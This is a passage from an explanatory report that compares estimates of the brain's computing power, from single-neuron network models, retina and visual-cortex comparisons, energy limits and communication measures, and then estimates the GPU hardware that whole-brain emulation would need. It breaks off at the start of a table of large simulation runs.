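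### Smaller models of the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues released their data and invited others to find more compact models. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents one that is also closer to the biology. Its ELM neuron has a set of memory units that fade at different speeds. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer combines the new input with these memories and updates them. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs, as if they lay on the same stretch of dendrite.

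| Model fitted to the pyramidal cell | Parameters | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Standard Branch-ELM | 8,104 | about 0.992 |
| ELM | 53,000 | above 0.991 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | above 0.991 |
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.991 |

The standard Branch-ELM needs less than a thousandth as many parameters as the seven-layer network. Even an ordinary LSTM, which carries information forward from one step to the next, needs only about one thirty-fifth as many. The seven-layer network computes each output from scratch using a window of past input, so much of its size seems to come from having no memory that carries over between steps.

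The point neuron also performs poorly. Integrate-and-fire did far worse than the others, and the ELM neuron got much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed its hidden layer. The ELM neuron also needed between 10 and 20 memory units, while integrate-and-fire has one. So this cell seems to combine its inputs in ways that a simple sum can't match, at least in the detailed model.

The small figures depend on certain conditions. Branch-ELM relies on information about which inputs are neighbours, and scrambling their order makes it perform worse. Spieler and colleagues warn that the required model size depends on how close a fit is needed and what the model is for.

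Human neurons may take more computation to model than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. With 128 units per layer, networks of every depth predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The proposed explanation is that human cells have larger and more complex dendrites and that their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Estimates based on rat neurons could therefore be too low for humans. But a comparison using one kind of network doesn't show by how much, and a better network design might shrink the human model too.

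Whether a brain-like system benefits from complex neurons is a separate question, which experiments on networks of such neurons can address. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of ELM neurons, in which researchers can vary the number of neurons independently of each neuron's complexity, which they increase by adding memory units. If many simple neurons could perform as well as fewer complex ones with less computation, a computer wouldn't need to copy the complex ones.

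### From one neuron to 86 billion

At 5 FLOP per millisecond, an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5,000 FLOP/s, and 86 billion of them take 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and 86 billion of them take 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 240 times as much. Neither total includes the computation for synapses.

The two networks that imitate the pyramidal cell do include its inputs. If each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the networks need roughly the following amounts of computation.

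| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 × 10^3 | 4.3 × 10^14 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| Branch-ELM | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Seven-layer network | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^21 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 1,100, although both models reproduce the same cell about equally well. A forecaster who used the 2021 result to estimate the whole brain's compute would have had to cut that estimate by three orders of magnitude in 2023, without any new discovery about neurons.

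Both rows also apply the compute estimate for a large pyramidal cell to every neuron in the brain. Most of these neurons are granule cells, which have very few synapses. Applying the Branch-ELM per-neuron estimate to only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though many cortical neurons are also smaller and simpler than the modeled cell.

### Dettmers's estimate

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated that the brain performs 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also collected an estimate by Ray Kurzweil, who had allowed 1,000 calculations per spike at each synapse to cover nonlinear dendrites and reached an upper figure of 10^19.

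Dettmers rejected the usual estimate, which multiplies synapses by spikes, because it treats dendrites as passive cables. Experiments had recently shown that dendrites produce their own spikes and that these matter for processing information. He instead chose a model in which a neuron filters its inputs, passes the result through a nonlinear function and fires with a probability that depends on the outcome.

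Dettmers matched each stage to part of a convolutional network, a type of AI system that applies the same small filters across an image. Transmitter release and receptors corresponded to the weights. A dendritic tree with its spikes resembled a layer of filters followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. On this view, a single neuron is much like a whole convolutional network. Dettmers assigned nearly all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum and focused on its Purkinje cells, which have about 100,000 synapses each by his count.

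Some of Dettmers's starting figures conflict. He estimated that the brain has about 10 trillion synapses, but he also gave the average neuron in the cerebellum 25,000 synapses and placed three quarters of the brain's neurons there. The last two figures imply 1.6 × 10^15 synapses in the cerebellum alone, 160 times his total for the whole brain. An average of 25,000 can't be right if most of the cells are granule cells. The cerebellum's small share of the brain's energy use is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it does almost all the computing. Dettmers took the average firing rate to be about 200 spikes a second, far more than Peter Lennie's energy calculation allows.

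The comparison with convolutional networks can't supply a number of operations, because it describes only the form of a neuron's computation, and networks of that form can be large or small. Dettmers's total works out to 12.5 billion FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. That is close to what the seven-layer network uses, and about 770 times what Branch-ELM uses to imitate a cell with active dendrites. Dettmers considered his figure a lower bound because it left out the work of genes and proteins inside the cell, but that omission would make it too low only if he had estimated the dendrites' computation correctly.

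## Estimates from brain function, energy and communication

Estimates built up from single neurons are very uncertain, because two networks that imitate the same neuron about equally well can differ a thousandfold in the computation they need. Forecasters can avoid modelling neurons in detail by measuring how much computation an existing program uses to do the job of one part of the brain, or by using clues from the brain's energy supply and the rate at which it moves information.

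### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it unusually well, and programs for robot vision did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, sets out the calculation:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (movement).
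2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching all of it therefore takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

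Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Rahul Sarpeshkar gives the retina a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large and cut the estimate to 4 × 10^12. Carlsmith also tried scaling by the number of neurons (a factor of 1,000 to 10,000) and the number of synapses (100,000 to a million), and his results run from 10^12 to 10^15. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues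 differ too much in structure to be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10^12 operations a second, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). He thought then that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. In the mid-1980s he used the retina for the first time, scaled up by neuron count and got 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14. He still expected computers to reach the target by about 2030, now for $1,000, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) put the arrival of cheap enough machines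 in the 2020s.

These dates are for hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots with computers of this speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. In *When will computer hardware*, he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the near-even match as support. But nobody had measured that efficiency. An efficiency of one thousandth would imply a brain of 3 × 10^15 instructions a second, and full efficiency would imply 3 × 10^12.

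### Newer models of the retina

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adapts to different light levels, anticipates where a moving object is going and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, and these networks need far more computation than Moravec estimated.

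A network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues described in 2019 uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one ganglion cell's output for one second. Most of that computation is in layers that many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only slightly more in total, which is about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million cells take 10^13 FLOP/s. For a 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, Carlsmith assumed no sharing and got 10^14 FLOP/s for a million cells. Scaling these two estimates to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

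Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17. The computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, and if only that many shared the first network, each would need roughly 200 times as much computation. Both networks take black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels or less, and nobody has shown that the networks need to be this large. Their task is also harder than that of Moravec's programs, because they predict the retina's actual spikes, while his programs only detected edges and movement.

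### Kurzweil's figures and dates

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, presents Moravec's estimate alongside others of the same kind. One is based on Lloyd Watts's software, which reproduces parts of the human hearing system. The software needed about 10^11 calculations per second to work out where a sound comes from. Kurzweil estimated that about 0.1% of the brain does this job, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. His estimates of this type ranged from 10^14 to 10^15, and he adopted 10^16 to be cautious. He used 10^19 for a copy detailed enough to preserve an individual's personality.

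Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020. Like Moravec, he expected human-level intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He set the "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, at 2045.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

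Carlsmith compared the visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes, with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label is among the network's five best guesses for about 95% of the test images, and one person who took the same kind of test scored 94.9%. The network uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate would take the network about 10^10 FLOP/s.

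Getting from there to the whole brain requires two more numbers. One is the share of the brain's capacity that goes into this kind of classification. The other is how much bigger the network would have to be to classify images as well as people really do, because the test flatters it. Photographs of the same kinds of object taken under different conditions can cut such a network's accuracy by 40 to 45 percentage points, and people recognise many more than 1,000 kinds of thing. The estimate is then:

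whole-brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × increase in size ÷ share of the brain

Carlsmith assumes that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. His middle estimate assigns 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, to classification and makes the network 100 times bigger. The result is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

| | Share of visual cortex | Share of brain | Increase in size | FLOP/s for the brain |
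| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

He calls these inputs "very made-up". The factor of 10 roughly corrects for the network's smaller images, and the factor of 100 matches a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. The factor of 1,000 multiplies this by another 10 for further improvements and has no source. The estimate also depends on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also finds and outlines every object in a picture, takes about 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, so starting from it would give a much higher estimate.

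The comparison has some basis. Both systems detect edges and curves, and in 2019 Cadena and colleagues found that a network trained only to classify images could predict activity in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1, where the cortex begins processing vision) better than earlier models. It explained 51.6% of the variance that a model could explain. But the images accounted for less than 15% of the variation in firing in nearly half of the 307 neurons recorded, and for about 28% on average in the rest.

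### Why matching a task is not matching a region

In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to images also reflect how the animal is moving, and their response to the same landmark depends on where in a maze the mouse thinks it is. Several experts told Carlsmith that the idea that the cortex is divided into specialised parts, each with one job, is losing support. If they are right, there may be no region that an image classifier replaces. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even "a very small fraction" may be wrong, because the question may have no answer.

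The same difficulty affects comparisons with any AI model that matches people at a task. Eric Drexler estimated in 2019 that a speech-recognition system called Deep Speech 2 reached roughly human accuracy with 10^9 FLOP/s. He assumed that recognising speech takes more than 0.1% of the brain, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. For translation, he used 10^11 FLOP/s and 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s. The FLOP/s for each system are fairly easy to calculate, but the brain estimates also depend on guesses about how much of the brain each task uses.

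Large language models make the guess harder. If a network with 1.8 × 10^12 parameters, running at 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, summarised documents as well as a trained person, then 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s would be enough for that job. The estimate for the whole brain would be 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s if summarising occupies a tenth of the brain, and 2.6 × 10^17 if it occupies a thousandth. But the network produces over 70 tokens a second, much faster than anyone writes, so a version that worked at human speed would need fewer FLOP/s. It also uses all its parameters for every token, including those that help only with other tasks, and correcting for this would lower the estimate further. If the network made mistakes on unusual documents that a person would avoid, correcting those mistakes might raise the estimate again.

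The method can give absurdly low estimates when the task suits computers. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes a computer one FLOP. If someone does it in their head in a minute, using a tenth of their brain, the method implies that the whole brain performs one FLOP every six seconds. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test than arithmetic or board games, because evolution shaped brains to do it. But the method only works for tasks that programs can already do, and programmers may have mastered those first because the tasks need relatively little computation. The estimates would then be too low for the rest of what the brain does.

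### The energy limit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum on the energy a computer uses when it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out this minimum in 1961.

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one. Its entropy, which measures the number of states a system could be in, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, that means releasing heat of at least:

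E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Converting erasures into FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each FLOP erases. Adding two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so the computer loses at least 8 bits unless it keeps a copy of an input. An ideal computer running on the brain's power supply could therefore perform about 10^21 such operations a second. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. The most efficient current design for multiplying 8-bit numbers erases about 500 bits per multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 operations a second.

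These limits apply to computers that work in the ordinary way, by erasing bits, and the brain may not work that way. A computation can avoid erasing bits if its output always determines its inputs. For example, factoring 35 into 5 and 7 loses no information, because multiplying them gives 35 again. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long can take an enormous number of FLOP, but in principle it doesn't have to erase any bits. So the energy limit alone doesn't rule out that reproducing the brain's work would take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

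Carlsmith closes the gap by assuming that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, or at least uses the energy that erasing one would take, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such a step. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both seemed to expect something like this. Riedel pointed out that perception throws away most of its input. For example, trillions of photons hit the eye, but the brain only needs to know whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, was less sure about the erasure assumption. He suggested that if useful ways of computing without erasure were available to evolution, brains might have relied on them from the start.

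The evidence about energy is stronger. One molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases about 25 kT, enough to erase 36 bits at Landauer's limit. A single spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion of these molecules, enough energy for about 90 billion erasures, though the spike only carries a simple signal. Computing near the limit also requires components that waste almost no energy, which engineers find extremely hard to build. The brain is warm and noisy, its parts are large, and it moves many of its signals by diffusion, which always increases entropy.

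Levy and Calvert (2021) reach a similar conclusion using a different method in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They measured a neuron's computation by how much information its output carries about its input, and found that the energy used per bit is about 10^8 times the theoretical minimum.

If a useful step takes at least one molecule of ATP, the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10^20 steps a second. Christiano was very confident that matching one FLOP would take the brain at least ten molecules, which lowers the maximum to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds arguments like these more persuasive than the theoretical limit, but they depend on what is known about the energy cells use and hardly at all on Landauer's principle. He therefore thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he denies that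 physics has proved this. At least one expert he consulted, Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought that some processes in the brain might come close to ideal efficiency.

### Moving information around

Computer designers try to balance calculation with the movement of data. If the brain's communication is easier to measure than its computation, a forecaster might use the communication to estimate the computation.

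AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a supercomputer can follow the links in a large random network. In the brain, neurons are treated as the nodes and synapses as the links, and each spike that arrives at a synapse counts as following one link. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain would have a TEPS of between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14. Eight leading supercomputers that AI Impacts examined performed a fairly consistent 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. Carlsmith reports that the brain would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s if it had the same ratio.

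The brain's score is the number of synapses multiplied by the firing rate, which is also the core of the mechanistic estimate. The only new part is the multiplier, which is 500 to 600 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. That multiplier comes from eight machines that people designed for their own purposes, and evolution need not have produced the same ratio in the brain.

Levy and Calvert's energy estimates give a reason to think that the brain does less computing per signal than a supercomputer does. An earlier version of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts the cortex's power use at 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much. But energy use doesn't measure the number of operations, and the brain may simply use little energy for each one. The ratio also depends on where communication stops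 and computation starts, which is hard to say for signals that travel only a short way along a dendrite.

The 0.1 watts would also lower the energy limit, since it could power only about 3 × 10^19 erasures a second. However, that figure covers only the cortex, and it holds only if the processes Levy and Calvert class as communication do no computing.

Christiano made a simpler comparison with the V100, a graphics processor. Assuming about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain's neurons send roughly 10^11 bytes a second to nearby neurons and 10^9 across the brain. The V100 moves more data over both ranges, with 10^12 bytes a second on the chip and 3 × 10^11 to other devices. From this comparison alone, one would guess that the brain performs no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

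Comparing memory gives a very different answer. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, while the V100 holds 3 × 10^10. Matching the brain's storage would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked these communication estimates and put little weight on them.

### The estimates side by side

| Method and basis | FLOP/s |
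| --- | --- |
| Mechanistic: fewer calculations than one per spike, by modelling groups of neurons | below 10^13 |
| Mechanistic: 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse | 10^13–10^17 |
| Mechanistic: a seven-layer network for every neuron | 10^21 |
| Function: Moravec's retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Function: Moravec's retina, scaled in other ways | 10^12–10^15 |
| Function: Kurzweil's working figure | 10^16 |
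| Function: networks that predict retinal spikes | 10^16–10^20 |
| Function: image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13–3 × 10^17 |
| Energy: 8-bit multiplication in current circuits | at most 10^19 |
| Energy: one ATP molecule per FLOP | at most 10^20 |
| Energy: 8 bits erased per FLOP | at most 10^21 |
| Energy: one bit erased per FLOP | at most 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication: comparison with a V100 | at most 10^14 |
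| Communication: traversed edges per second | 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

Moravec and Kurzweil counted calculations or instructions, which the table treats as FLOP. The energy rows give upper limits, so they can't help to choose between the estimates below them.

Many of the rows fall between 10^13 and 10^17, but this is weaker support for that range than it looks because the estimates are not fully independent. Kurzweil used Moravec's result. The traversed-edges estimate uses the same synapses and spikes as the mechanistic one. The visual-cortex estimate has two inputs so poorly constrained that they could change it by several orders of magnitude, and the person who chose them had already studied the mechanistic range. The energy estimates are arguably the most independent, because they would still hold if neuroscientists were wrong about how neurons compute. Carlsmith values them for that reason,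 though they only exclude very large numbers.

Carlsmith takes the visual-cortex comparison as weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low. For the true figure to be well above that, the image classifier would have to use only about a thousandth of the computation needed to match 1% of V1, which he finds hard to believe.

The case for the highest mechanistic estimate is much weaker than it was in 2020, because the same calculation gives only about 10^18 with the smaller Branch-ELM model.

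In 2020, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. "More likely than not" implies only a probability above 50%. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. He also gave a median estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s, but only for running one particular type of brain-like model.

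## Computing power needed to simulate a whole brain

Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate for software that can do the brain's tasks by any method. An emulation has to do them the way the brain does, which can take far more computation, just as simulating a chip transistor by transistor takes far more than doing the same arithmetic directly. Because nobody knows which details the brain's abilities depend on, an emulation may also have to include many that don't matter.

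### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the levels of detail at which someone might simulate a human brain and estimated the computing power needed to run each simulation in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse | 10^18 |
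| Electrophysiology | Ion channels and currents in each part of a cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Amounts of each protein as well | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes | The states those proteins are in | 10^27 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are | 10^30 |

The range covers 15 orders of magnitude, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". The roadmap's storage estimates vary almost as much, from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The level that needs the least computing power wouldn't count as an emulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum criteria, because it has no individual neurons.

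Simulating a whole brain atom by atom looks infeasible for now. Atom-level simulations of a single ion channel usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the fastest machines, but the channel may take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect these simulations to supply measurements for simpler models.

### Two reference models

Zanichelli and colleagues based their own estimates on two models that bracket much of the current work in complexity. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and each arriving spike produces a current that rises and then decays. The more complex one has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, probably enough to capture some computation in the dendrites. Its synapses follow Tsodyks and Markram's rule, in which spikes use up a synapse's supply of transmitter, which then recovers. Neither model includes glia, neuromodulators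 or long-term learning, so neither could form new memories.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the second model's compute requirements from the data behind the 2025 report. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, simulating a neuron takes 3.45 million FLOP/s (345 FLOP per step) and simulating a synapse takes 80,000 FLOP/s (8 FLOP per step). An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s. The table multiplies these figures by the number of neurons and synapses in each animal. For the integrate-and-fire model, it uses one FLOP per synapse per step, which is a bare minimum.

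| | Worm | Fly | Mouse | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 6,200 | 50 million | 2.2 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| Integrate-and-fire, FLOP/s | at least 6 × 10^7 | at least 5 × 10^11 | at least 2 × 10^15 | at least 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Five compartments, FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^9 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^19 |

The human total agrees with the figure of about 10^19 on the website of Zanichelli and colleagues. The mouse total is about twice the website's figure of 5 to 10 × 10^15. The mouse total assumes 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre of brain, and a lower average density would remove the difference.

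With five compartments per neuron, synapses account for 98% of the human total, so the detail of the neuron model hardly affects the result, though it would with many more compartments. If each of the 639 compartments in the rat pyramidal cell model needed as much computation as one of these five, 86 billion such cells would require 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s before counting any synapses.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

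These totals include 10,000 updates a second for every synapse, though only about one spike a second reaches it. An event-driven simulation skips the updates in between. Between spikes, the quantities in the Tsodyks-Markram rule follow exponential curves, so a program can leave the synapse alone and calculate its present state when the next spike arrives. If x is the fraction of transmitter available and x₀ is the fraction left after the last spike, then after time t:

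x = 1 − (1 − x₀)·e^(−t/τ)

Suppose a spike leaves half the transmitter and the recovery time τ is 100 milliseconds. The formula puts the transmitter at 93% of its full level after 200 milliseconds. Calculating the same recovery in steps of 0.1 milliseconds takes 2,000 updates.

One such calculation takes more operations than one ordinary update because it involves three exponentials and some bookkeeping. The LessWrong essay estimates about 100 FLOP per spike by counting the operations. At one spike a second, simulating a synapse then takes 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. At three spikes a second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

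The reduction for the whole brain is smaller because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and still need updating at every time step. With event-driven synapses, the human total falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of about 44. The mouse total falls by a factor of about 70 and the fly total by about 9. The worm total would fall by only a third even if all its neurons fired spikes, and most don't. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the more complex model's requirements drop by several orders of magnitude for every animal, but this doesn't follow from the compute needed per neuron and synapse. Their claim is closer to the truth for integrate-and-fire neurons. At 10 FLOP per spike, simulating a human brain made of these neurons would take 2 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a few hundred to a thousand times less than with constant updates.

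This accounts for most of the difference between 1.4 × 10^19 and the much lower figures that other forecasters use. Carlsmith's main estimate also counts only spikes. At one spike a second and 100 FLOP per spike, the synapses take 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, well inside his range. The remaining 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s comes from the neurons, which take 3.45 million FLOP/s each, more than his maximum of one million. The figures therefore differ because of choices about when to update a synapse and how finely to divide a neuron, not because of rival findings about how much the brain computes.

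In practice a program won't achieve the full saving, because it has to track which spikes are due where. In a dense network with high firing rates, that work can cancel much of the benefit. The essay allows for a reduction of 10 to 50 times overall. Some engineers have built the principle into hardware, such as Hala Point, a system Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024 with room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Most software for ordinary graphics processors still doesn't support the principle well.

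### Memory and the links between chips

Even the reduced total understates the difficulty, because a simulator spends most of its time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a chip used to train many recent AI models, can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and read about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It therefore needs to do about 22 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. A synapse takes up about 16 bytes and needs 8 operations per step, or half an operation per byte, so those units would be idle about 98% of the time.

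Updating every synapse in a human-sized model at every step requires reading 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second, which would take about 9 million H100s. The arithmetic alone would take about 209,000, and storing the synapses would take 34,000.

AI training avoids much of this problem because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a chip can use each number many times after fetching it. H100s do this multiplication on special circuits called tensor cores, which account for most of their advertised speed. Zanichelli and colleagues judged that a human brain emulation would be within reach of xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. But brain simulations can't use the tensor cores well because their connections are scattered and irregular. Without the tensor cores, the cluster's peak is about 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 32 bits, half of what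 the five-compartment model needs with constant updates.

Faster chips have made the imbalance worse. Peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over twenty years, those rates compound to increases of roughly 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer that came into service two decades later. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold between the two machines, while memory grew only 540-fold.

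Event-driven updating reduces the bandwidth needed, since idle synapses no longer have to be read. It doesn't reduce the capacity needed, because idle synapses must still be stored. The website of Zanichelli and colleagues gives a storage requirement of 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes).

A neuron's targets may be spread over thousands of processors, all of which must receive its spikes, and the messages are too small to use the links between machines efficiently. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that messages averaged 357 bytes in a human-scale run, on a network that reaches full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth. Their software bundles messages going the same way and sends some of them early, using the fact that spikes in a real brain take time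 to travel. This raised overall performance by 59% to 262%, depending on the test.

### How many chips a human emulation would need

The LessWrong essay estimates that running one human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central estimate of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The author says they used the language model Claude extensively for the estimates, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

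The essay starts from 1.7 × 10^14 synapses at 16 bytes each, or 2.7 petabytes. Adding the data needed for long-term learning doubles this, and storing some of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces it to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model fills about 44,000 of them. The essay rounds this to 40,000 and treats it as the pessimistic case.

The lower figures assume that a simulator could delete the weakest synapses, since many synapses are weak. Deleting about 43% of them would shrink the model to 2 petabytes, the central case, and deleting about 71% would shrink it to 1 petabyte, the optimistic case. The essay acknowledges that nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such deletions. The pessimistic case could also rise from 40,000 chips to 56,000, because the model would need about 4.5 petabytes if the data for learning had to stay at 32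 bits.

The essay's speed calculation has a larger gap, because it leaves out the time spent moving the neurons' own data. The essay calculates that each of 20,000 chips would hold 4.3 million neurons and could do the arithmetic for one step in 11 microseconds. Since a step represents 100 microseconds of brain time, it concludes that emulations might run up to five times faster than real time. But each compartment has at least four changing quantities (the voltage and the three gate variables), so a five-compartment neuron has 20. At two bytes each, reading and rewriting them for 4.3 million neurons means moving 344 million bytes, which takes an H100 about 115 microseconds. That is ten times as long as the arithmetic and slightly too slow for real time.

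Better programming might fix this by having a chip fetch a neuron's data once, advance the neuron several steps and then write the data back, though spikes from nearby neurons would limit the number of steps. So the essay's range is a reasonable guess at how many chips could hold a human-sized model, if one accepts the deletions. It is much less certain that those chips could run the model in real time.

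The number of chips needed also depends more on their memory than their speed. A Blackwell Ultra, with 288 gigabytes, could replace three or four H100s for this purpose, so the model without deletions would need 12,000 to 16,000 Blackwell Ultras. Forecasters often convert the world's stock of AI chips into "H100-equivalents" by arithmetic speed, which is a poor measure of how many emulations the chips could run.

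### Simulations so far

Several teams have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, or nearly as many. The largest runs differ greatly in how they model each neuron.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
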